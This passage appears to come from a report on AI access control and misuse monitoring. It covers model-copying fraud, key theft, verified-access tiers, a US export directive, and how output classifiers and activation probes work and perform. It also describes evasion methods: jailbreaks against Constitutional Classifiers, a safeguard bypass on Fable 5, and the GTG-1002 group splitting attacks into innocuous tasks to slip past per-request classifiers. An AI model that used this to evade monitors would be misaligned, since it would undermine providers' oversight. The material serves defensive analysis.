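In response, Anthropic built tools to detect copying and coordinated accounts, and shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the fraudsters had exploited most often. Some of the burden of these checks falls on students and new companies, who may have little evidence that they are genuine.

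The copying continued, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relays a Bloomberg report on Anthropic's September 2026 findings. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, nearly seven times the total it reported in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

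Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send its customers' questions to Claude and had presented the answers as its own. Moonshot passed on nearly 300,000 questions in one ten-day period. If Moonshot spread them evenly, each account sent about six a day, well within the range of an ordinary user. Moonshot's customers didn't know that Claude was answering them, and Anthropic couldn't identify those customers from its account records.

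Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the February findings to argue for American export controls on advanced chips. Outsiders can't easily check its attributions. *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites CNBC as reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't respond to its questions. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. This second accusation makes it more credible that the practice occurs, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

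### Protecting keys from theft

Customers can replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials. The customer's program proves its identity to a login service, receives a token that works for perhaps an hour, and requests another when that one expires. A token left in published code will usually have expired by the time someone finds it. Microsoft recommends its login service, Entra ID, over API keys for production applications.

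In the million-dollar theft, a credential that lasted an hour might have limited the loss to roughly $125,000, assuming the thief spent at a steady rate and couldn't get another credential. But an intruder who controls the customer's machine or cloud account can often get a new one. Short-lived credentials also take more work to set up than an API key, and a fault in the login service can stop every program that depends on it.

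Providers can also make keys harder to use away from the customer's own systems. The simplest method is to accept a key only from network addresses that the customer has listed. Under a stricter method, the customer's device signs each request with a second secret that never leaves the device, so a thief who copies the key can't produce a valid signature. Network restrictions are inconvenient for staff who travel, and device restrictions complicate programs that move between cloud machines. Neither restriction stops an intruder who sends requests from the customer's own device.

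A spending cap limits the damage however the thief got the key. With an enforced cap of $2,000 a day, the victim of the eight-hour theft would have lost about $2,000, unless the thief could raise the cap. A cap seems the best value of these defences, but it can also stop legitimate work. On the first day of the school holidays, the hotel chain's booking assistant might reach its cap by noon. The chain could set an alert at half the cap and have someone available to raise the cap.

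Caps don't reveal a thief who spends little. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who uses two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, but one who uses far fewer may go unnoticed.

Scanning for leaked keys can catch some thefts before they do any harm. Many providers give their keys a recognisable format, so software can search public code for them and either warn the owner or revoke them. Customers can run the same search before they publish code. Thieves also search public code, and Help Net Security describes a group that collected keys from GitHub this way. A warning emailed outside working hours may therefore be read too late. Automatic revocation is faster, but it can shut down a working product without notice. Scans of public code also miss keys that thieves take from private systems.

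### Linking related accounts

Protecting keys doesn't stop someone who opens fraudulent accounts, because they don't need to steal keys. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together and apply one limit to them all. If it linked all 10,000 accounts in the earlier calculation and held them to a single account's limit, collecting 10 million answers would again take 10,000 days.

Adevărul reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described it as a warning sign when an account sends thousands of questions instead of a few dozen, or when a very large number of new accounts suddenly appears. The networks can also buy stolen card details. Like an API key, a card number may work for whoever has it, so a successful payment is weak evidence of a customer's identity.

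A provider can mistakenly link unrelated accounts. Students on the same course may all sign up in the first week of term, use the university's network and ask about the same assignment. If the provider treats them as one customer, it could cut off the whole class. It can also miss real connections when a reseller spreads its accounts across several companies' platforms. Companies can find more of these connections by sharing evidence, but this reduces the privacy of the customers whose data they share.

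Klein thinks the fraud is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down. Slowing it makes sense for model copying, because a competitor needs many answers and a delay can make them less valuable. A delay helps much less when a single answer could be dangerous.

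## Verified access for selected outside users

When a single answer could be dangerous, the provider needs to know more about the user before the model answers. Under verified access, the provider gives outsiders access to a model, or to one of its abilities, only after checking who they are, whom they work for or what they plan to do. These users are outsiders, but the provider chooses them, much as a company chooses its staff.

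The most developed schemes are for cybersecurity. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in, and the hospital and the criminal may ask the same question. A classifier given only the question can't distinguish between them, so the provider has to consider who is asking.

### What a provider can check

A passport and a live photograph can link an account to a real person, but they don't show what that person intends to do, and forgers now have better tools. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) cites a survey in which 58 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion reported AI-generated documents or deepfake-related attacks in the previous year. The figure doesn't show how many forgeries succeeded, and Trulioo, which helped produce the research, sells identity checks.

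Checking an organisation is often easier than checking each person who works there. Company registers, contracts and work email addresses can confirm that a business exists and that the applicant works there. The business then vouches for its own staff, so the provider does not have to examine thousands of people. However, the provider then depends on the business to hire carefully and to promptly close the accounts of people who leave.

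A network address suggests which country a request comes from, unless the user routes the traffic through another country. It doesn't show the user's nationality, since a Canadian may work in Texas. A provider can also ask how an applicant stores its keys and who can use them. An auditor can confirm the answers, though even a good audit only describes the applicant's security at the time it was done.

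An applicant's purpose is the most useful thing to know and the hardest to establish. Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, but a criminal could submit the same project description as an honest tester. The provider can look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of responsibly reported vulnerabilities, or ask for the client's written permission. After approval, it can compare how the account is used with what the applicant promised. This can reveal what an application form would not, such as someone using an account approved for malware analysis to probe a bank's network.

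### Restricting one ability or the whole model

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's strategy for preventing severe harm from advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They suggest limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses, alongside monitoring. This reduces the number of people who can attempt misuse. They would also consider restricting users who often set off the safety monitors, so approval need not be permanent.

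A provider can restrict a whole model to verified users, or restrict only its dangerous ability. To restrict only the ability, it offers the model in two forms, with and without that ability, and checks permission only when a request needs the restricted form. Suppose a hospital's IT manager asks for help with a staff rota. Software classifies the request as harmless, and the model answers without any check on who she is. She then asks for working code to exploit a flaw in the hospital's infusion pumps. The software classifies this as a request for the restricted ability and checks whether her account has permission. If it doesn't, she gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

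Ideally, the restricted version of the model would lack the capability altogether. Shah and colleagues note that removing a capability remains technically hard to achieve and may damage too many useful ones. In practice, the provider usually leaves the capability in the model and uses classifiers to restrict access to it.

Restricting the whole model is more secure in one respect, because unapproved users can't use it and so can't trick it. The provider also doesn't have to decide which requests are dangerous. But an unapproved translator then loses access to an excellent translation tool because it is also good at hacking. If the provider instead uses a classifier to block only hacking requests, the translator can use the model, but other unapproved users can try to deceive the classifier.

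### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic tried both approaches within three months. In April 2026 it restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that would use it to secure important software. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also had access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

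On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic also chose members based on how much damage an attack on them could cause, so a trustworthy company could still be too small to qualify. For most members, it estimated that an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

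A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. At launch, Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions had no such switch. That figure covers all users, so a security specialist would presumably see far more switches than a novelist.

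Anthropic also planned a programme to give biology researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones. A virologist could ask detailed questions about viruses without also gaining access to the model's hacking abilities. This applies the principle of least privilege to a model's abilities, which a provider can do only if it can control access to them separately.

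Approved users are still monitored. Anthropic requires that all traffic on models of this class be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, and promised not to train new models on it.

### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table below summarises the terms given in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). A red team is a group that attacks a system to test it.

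| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Remaining limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | No penetration testing or simulated attacks |
| Red Team Access | Company and government red teams, and security testing firms, but not individuals | Penetration tests and simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test | Live blocks on ransomware, tests of high-risk safety systems and other acts that could cause physical harm or wide disruption |
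| Specialized Access | A small group of organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers | Testing of these high-risk systems | The fewest blocks of any tier |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for the models they already use. People without approval can still use the public models to review code, repair known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in source code they own.

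Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten tasks that each require a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each task five times per tier. Without approval, the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none and the model completed 34 of the 50.

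The Red Team tier's success rate was 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards. On this test, a member of the Red Team tier therefore gets practically everything the model can do, and protection depends on approving the right organisation and watching what it does. The blocks on ransomware and safety systems may still matter, but these tasks evidently didn't trigger them. The results also don't show how often Defense Access interrupts legitimate work, because the test uses multi-stage attacks, which that tier is supposed to stop.

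The programme requires members to let Anthropic retain their data, with a temporary exception. Organisations that Anthropic has already allowed to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention may join the programme without it too, until a new system lets eligible companies keep the records in their own cloud storage. Until then, investigators will have less to examine if one of these organisations misuses the model or loses control of an account.

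### OpenAI's limited releases

OpenAI has its own tiers for security work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, mentions Trusted Access for Cyber, which covers GPT-5.5, and a separate GPT-5.5 Cyber. RUSI reports that some security researchers complain that they don't understand what kind of access they have or how freely they can test a model.

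In June 2026, OpenAI briefly restricted access to a whole model, GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, it released a preview to a small group of partners and planned a wider release in the following weeks. Wingrove and Metz (2026) write in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government had approved these partners. OpenAI itself said that their participation "has been shared with the government", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Sharing a list gives officials less power than approving one, but the difference may matter little to a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's model.

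### The US export directive

The competitor, Anthropic, received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter placed both models under export control. Anthropic needed an individual licence before it gave any foreign national access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg account in News Times (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including its own foreign employees.

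The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, to whom the order didn't apply.

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

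Anthropic answered that the report showed no capability unique to its new models. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the directive withheld a capability that anyone could get from other models. However, Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that the company hadn't taken Amazon's warning seriously.

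The directive was also legally unusual. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated use of the model through an API as an export, although it had concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

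On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100, including government agencies. The exemption covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed unavailable.

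The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also stopped more harmless coding requests. Approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners in the US and abroad. According to S&P Global (2026), the under secretary responsible for export controls told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to.

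### Sorting users by employer

The government's letter of 12 June based access to Mythos 5 on a user's nationality, but its letter of 26 June based access on the user's employer instead. A Canadian engineer at an approved American company could then use the model again, while in practice an American at a company missing from the list could not.

A provider can check a user's employer much more easily than their nationality. Anthropic already has an account and a contract with each organisation, so it can give the approved ones access without checking passports. A nationality rule has to cover every program that uses the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for customers, warns that foreign staff may reach a model through internal tools, agents or any system that passes prompts along. A sales assistant in Toronto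 might use Fable 5 every day through such a system without knowing it, and Anthropic wouldn't know either.

A user's employer is weak evidence of who will ultimately use the model's help. Semafor reports that US officials had worried about Glasswing partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Approved organisations also have to manage their own user accounts. The exemption, as Axios quotes it, mentions their foreign employees but not their contractors, who often use the same logins and tools.

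The episode also complicates any rule that separates internal from external deployment. The ban applied equally to anonymous foreign customers and to foreign researchers on Anthropic's staff, even though the company had hired and vetted those researchers and could monitor them at work, which is most of what makes employees safer users. The second letter restored the distinction for Mythos 5 by exempting Anthropic's staff as a group. A developer that expects more such orders would need to record nationality in its staff permissions, as companies that handle controlled military technology already do, so that it could comply without switching a model off for everyone.

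### Access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators may need to see more of a model than any customer does. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests requires only black-box access, which lets evaluators ask questions and read the answers. Testing for hidden aims might require grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the model's internal calculations, or white-box access, which includes the weights and training data. Developers withhold access because they worry about losing their most valuable secrets, and evaluators then can't test the model properly.

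Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to break this deadlock with an Access–Risk Matrix. RUSI published it in May 2026 after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. The matrix compares six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, with seven risks:

- theft of the model
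- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists

The paper rates the severity of each combination and matches the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls. It also says whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them.

Suppose an evaluator asks for a month of access to a model's internal calculations. The evaluator and the developer can look up the risks of that type of access and agree on controls for the highest-rated ones, without debating whether the evaluator is trustworthy in general. The developer might provide a secure room and an account that expires after the month, and the evaluator might limit the work to two named people. If a later test only requires querying the model, most of these controls become unnecessary.

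The ratings are experts' judgements and don't measure how often anything goes wrong. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect to revise the matrix. It covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators. Google supported the project, and staff from leading developers attended the workshops. Their involvement probably makes the controls more practical, but it may also have made the group more attentive to developers' secrets than to evaluators' needs.

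A shared list of risks doesn't determine how much access an evaluator should get. According to RUSI's commentary, the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is also their regulator. Governments can negotiate better terms than small research groups can. On 30 June, Anthropic promised selected US government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with technical staff to help with testing.

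### Small defenders and foreign users

Verified access tends to favour organisations that are already large and well known. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Wingrove and Metz put the membership that month at about 200 firms, so for every member, at least a thousand others would probably need the tools.

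Members used their access to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Help Net Security. The total is approximate because it comes from surveys of only some of the partners, who classified their findings in different ways. Even if the number were much smaller, organisations outside the programme would have been missing a valuable way to find vulnerabilities while attackers waited for similar models to become public.

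Defense Access partly meets this objection, because small firms, maintainers and individuals can apply. A talented newcomer with no record of reporting vulnerabilities may still struggle to get access. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) also launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models, and a programme that sends engineers to help defend power grids and water systems. Scanning seems a particularly good answer for volunteers, who get the results without anyone having to trust them with the model. But it helps only if they can act on the results. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws, and a volunteer with a full-time job may not have time to read 50 reports.

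Good security and an honest purpose may not be enough to guarantee access for users outside the United States. RUSI argues that the June shutdown showed allies that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to an advanced model overnight. It expects more governments to turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen, which have no provider to check permissions. Strict access controls could then push users towards models that neither Washington nor any American company can do much to control. Anthropic has responded by recruiting partners abroad, but the directive showed that it can't guarantee their access.

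### Who decides

RUSI accepts that tiers can be reasonable but objects to tiers without accountability. It asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what applicants can do if they are refused. Anthropic has now published eligibility rules and rough waiting times for its security tiers, which partly answers these questions. Applicants still have to persuade a company that may also compete with them or want their business.

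Government control isn't automatically better. Shevlane had suggested that public bodies could set the terms of access. In June 2026 a government did so through a letter to one company, with a list of approved organisations that the letter's author could change at any time. The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government previews of new models, but the threshold that determines which models it covers is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office powers to demand information and evaluate models on a published legal basis. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

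RUSI also warns of capture. A developer that needs official approval and hopes for government contracts has little reason to refuse a request from the same officials. If each company negotiates alone, the government can press hardest on whichever is weakest at the time. A shared standard would make refusal easier, because a company could point to terms its competitors had also accepted. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to judge how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. It would score the new abilities an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. It might have prevented some of the argument in June if the government had agreed to use it.

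### After the provider admits a partner

A provider's approval is based on what an organisation was like when it applied. A year later, an approved bank can hire a dishonest analyst or leave a key in a shared folder. In April, contractors used a stolen key to access Mythos Preview despite its limited release. VKTR links to a story headlined "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch", which may concern the same incident.

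Providers can reduce this danger with the controls that companies use for their own staff, such as individual accounts, hardware keys and permissions that expire with a project. They can require partners to report a stolen credential within hours. Providers can't inspect a partner's laptops or interview its employees as an employer could, so they have to rely more on records of what each account does. This makes the exception for customers with no data retention a weakness, even if those customers have good reasons for wanting privacy.

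A provider could avoid the problem by giving no outside users access, but then defenders would lose their head start. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, verified access is most useful in the months before such models spread, and only to partners that use the time to fix the flaws they find.

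## Automated monitoring of model outputs

After approving a customer, a provider still has to monitor how the customer uses the model. A large service handles too many requests for people to read, so software does most of the monitoring. It examines the model's outputs, including the actions an agent takes through its tools, and blocks, flags or records them.

### Four forms of monitoring

Monitoring takes four main forms, which differ in how much evidence the software has when it decides. Waiting for more evidence usually improves the decision but gives a harmful project more time to succeed.

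| Form | Input | Decision | Delay | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking during generation | The request and the answer so far | Is this answer becoming harmful? | Moments | Block the answer or switch to a weaker model |
| Review after the answer | A complete, stored conversation | Did this conversation break the rules? | Minutes to days | Warn the customer or refer the case to a person |
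| Patterns across an account's requests | The account's history, and that of linked accounts | Do these requests add up to a harmful project? | Often days or weeks | Suspend the account and warn any victims |
| Trajectory monitoring | An agent's instructions and everything it has done in the task | Is the agent heading for a result nobody approved? | Seconds to minutes, during the task | Pause the agent and alert a person |

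Only blocking during generation can keep a dangerous answer from the user. Monitoring software scores the text in batches as the model produces it, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. The software often has to decide before the answer is complete, and a false alarm cuts off an honest user's answer mid-sentence.

Review after the user has received an answer can use the whole conversation, a slower and more accurate model, and human reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum thinks people may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but notes that they work slowly and may have to read private material. At Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees assess flagged content when the classifier isn't confident enough or the context is complicated. Because this review happens after the answer is delivered, it mainly helps to prevent further misuse.

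An organisation that runs an open-weight model can use Google's ShieldGemma or Meta's Llama Guard, which are language models trained to label harmful text, instead of building its own classifier. Simpler programs can handle some jobs. Meta's CodeShield, for example, searches generated code for known insecure patterns. Such programs are fast and give the same result every time, but they miss problems that depend on context.

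### Error rates and a worked example

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold score for flagging a request usually raises both. A classifier that flagged everything would have a true-positive rate of 100 per cent, but it would be useless because its false-positive rate would also be 100 per cent.

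A classifier's detection rate and false-positive rate do not show how many of its alarms are real, because that also depends on how rare harmful requests are. For example, a service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day.

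In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

h × t ÷ (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is one in 100,000, so just under 1 per cent of the alarms are real. Reading every alarm, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours, or a full day's work for about 100 people.

The service can pass the flagged requests to a second, more careful classifier. If this classifier keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which two people could read in a day. But the service then misses 14 or 15 harmful requests a day instead of five.

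This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. Both might well flag a harmless question about anthrax vaccines. If the second classifier kept 20 per cent of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 2,000 would remain. The second classifier is therefore more useful if it uses different evidence from the first.

If a company's staff send 20,000 requests a day, with the same classifier and the same share of harmful requests, the first stage produces about 20 false alarms a day. One person can read these in under two hours.

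| Deployment and stage | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, first stage | 95 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| External, second stage | About 86 | About 100 | About 46% |
| Internal, first stage | About one every five days | About 20 | About 1% |

The company doesn't need the second stage, so it keeps the true alarms that stage would discard. It could also lower the threshold to catch more. If that raised the false-positive rate to 1 per cent, a small team could still manage the resulting 200 false alarms a day.

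Monitoring may therefore be easier internally than externally, although the common rule, unlike RAND's checklist, assigns it mainly to external deployments.

The advantage comes entirely from the lower volume. An internal alarm is no more likely to be real than an external one, and someone who reads 100 false alarms for every true one may stop reading them carefully. Some internal deployments are also large. Anthropic's contractors averaged more than 350,000 conversations a day, which would produce over 350 false alarms daily at the same rate. A company's biologists may also set off a weapons classifier much more often than its accountants.

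### How well Anthropic's classifiers perform

Anthropic has published results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may help with. It might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, then trains the classifiers on them.

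Anthropic tests its classifiers against jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should stop. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power.

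An updated version was more practical. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while refusing an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests and using 23.7 per cent more computation. Participants in a public competition to break it found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The oldest uses separate classifiers for the request and the answer. The second uses an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request, because whether a sentence about heating a mixture is dangerous can depend on the question it answers. The third reduces compute by having a small exchange classifier screen all the traffic and pass about 10 per cent of it to a larger one. The newest replaces the small classifier with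 a probe, a check that uses even less compute.

Human testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. If a single technique produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions, the researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability.

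| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live requests flagged | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in computing overhead is the clearest result. According to Anthropic, the newest design adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 version. At 1 per cent, a provider has little financial reason to monitor only some of its traffic.

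The evidence on security is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the newest design. They would have found between three and four at the oldest design's rate, and between one and two at the rate of the design with two exchange classifiers. The results therefore can't show whether the newest design is safer than the one with two exchange classifiers. The researchers also changed the questions, the payments to testers and the protected model between some of the tests.

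Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest design in about 1,700 hours of testing. Expert testers outside the payment programme found some for the design with two exchange classifiers, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The newest design flagged about 0.05 per cent of requests in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The researchers ran it as a shadow deployment, in which the software scores real requests but doesn't block them. At that rate, the illustrative service would refuse about 5,000 of its 10 million requests a day. Anthropic highlights an 87 per cent fall from the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent. The fall is only about a third compared with the oldest design in the newer paper, and two of the other designs flagged fewer requests than the newest one.

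Anthropic describes the 0.05 per cent figure as refusals of harmless requests, but in the paper it covers all flagged requests, including harmful ones. The difference is probably small because harmful requests are rare.

Cunningham and colleagues all worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. British and American government institutes also tested versions of the system. The published tests cover only weapons questions, so they provide little evidence about fraud or hacking, where an honest user and a criminal often send the same request.

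### How the probe works

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the text is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training determines w and b.

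A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already produced. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe was harder because the labels applied to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless sentences, and only one goes on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave more weight to the points where the probe's score was highest, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm.

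If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, before their conversion into probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

About 5.5 per cent of real traffic reached this second stage, which would be 550,000 requests a day on the illustrative service. The first threshold can be this loose only because the system does not refuse everything the probe flags, and most users whose requests reach the second stage still get their answers.

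In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched the separate classifier's less closely than two such classifiers' scores matched each other. This suggests that the probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes, which a two-stage system needs. However, the probe alone was more likely than the classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, so an organisation can add one only to a model it runs itself. PayPal could add probes to its own copies of open-weight models, but for the models it uses through an API, it can check only the text that goes in and out.

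### GTG-1002 and the limits of judging single requests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed the group had broken into a handful of them.

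A classifier that judged one request at a time would have had little evidence of an attack. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that a professional security tester might also request, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and presented them as legitimate testing.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At the peak, the group's accounts sent thousands of requests, at several operations a second, which no person could do by hand. They also sent Claude far more data than it wrote back, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Anthropic cites both patterns as evidence that Claude was working largely alone, and estimates that it did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person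 spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the exact delay before detection is unknown. But by the time it noticed, the group had entered several networks and copied data from at least one technology company. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so some accounts may have stayed active for part of that time. Account-level monitoring still cut the campaign short and let Anthropic warn the victims.

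Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier, but the group's methods still spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports similar methods among state agencies, criminals and lone hackers. In one attack, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

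A monitor that needs several days of history can't stop a three-hour attack, but it may still protect the attacker's next target. One criminal in the report used a stolen AI key to attack several organisations over about three weeks. Detecting the criminal after two days would have been too late for the first victim but might have protected the others.

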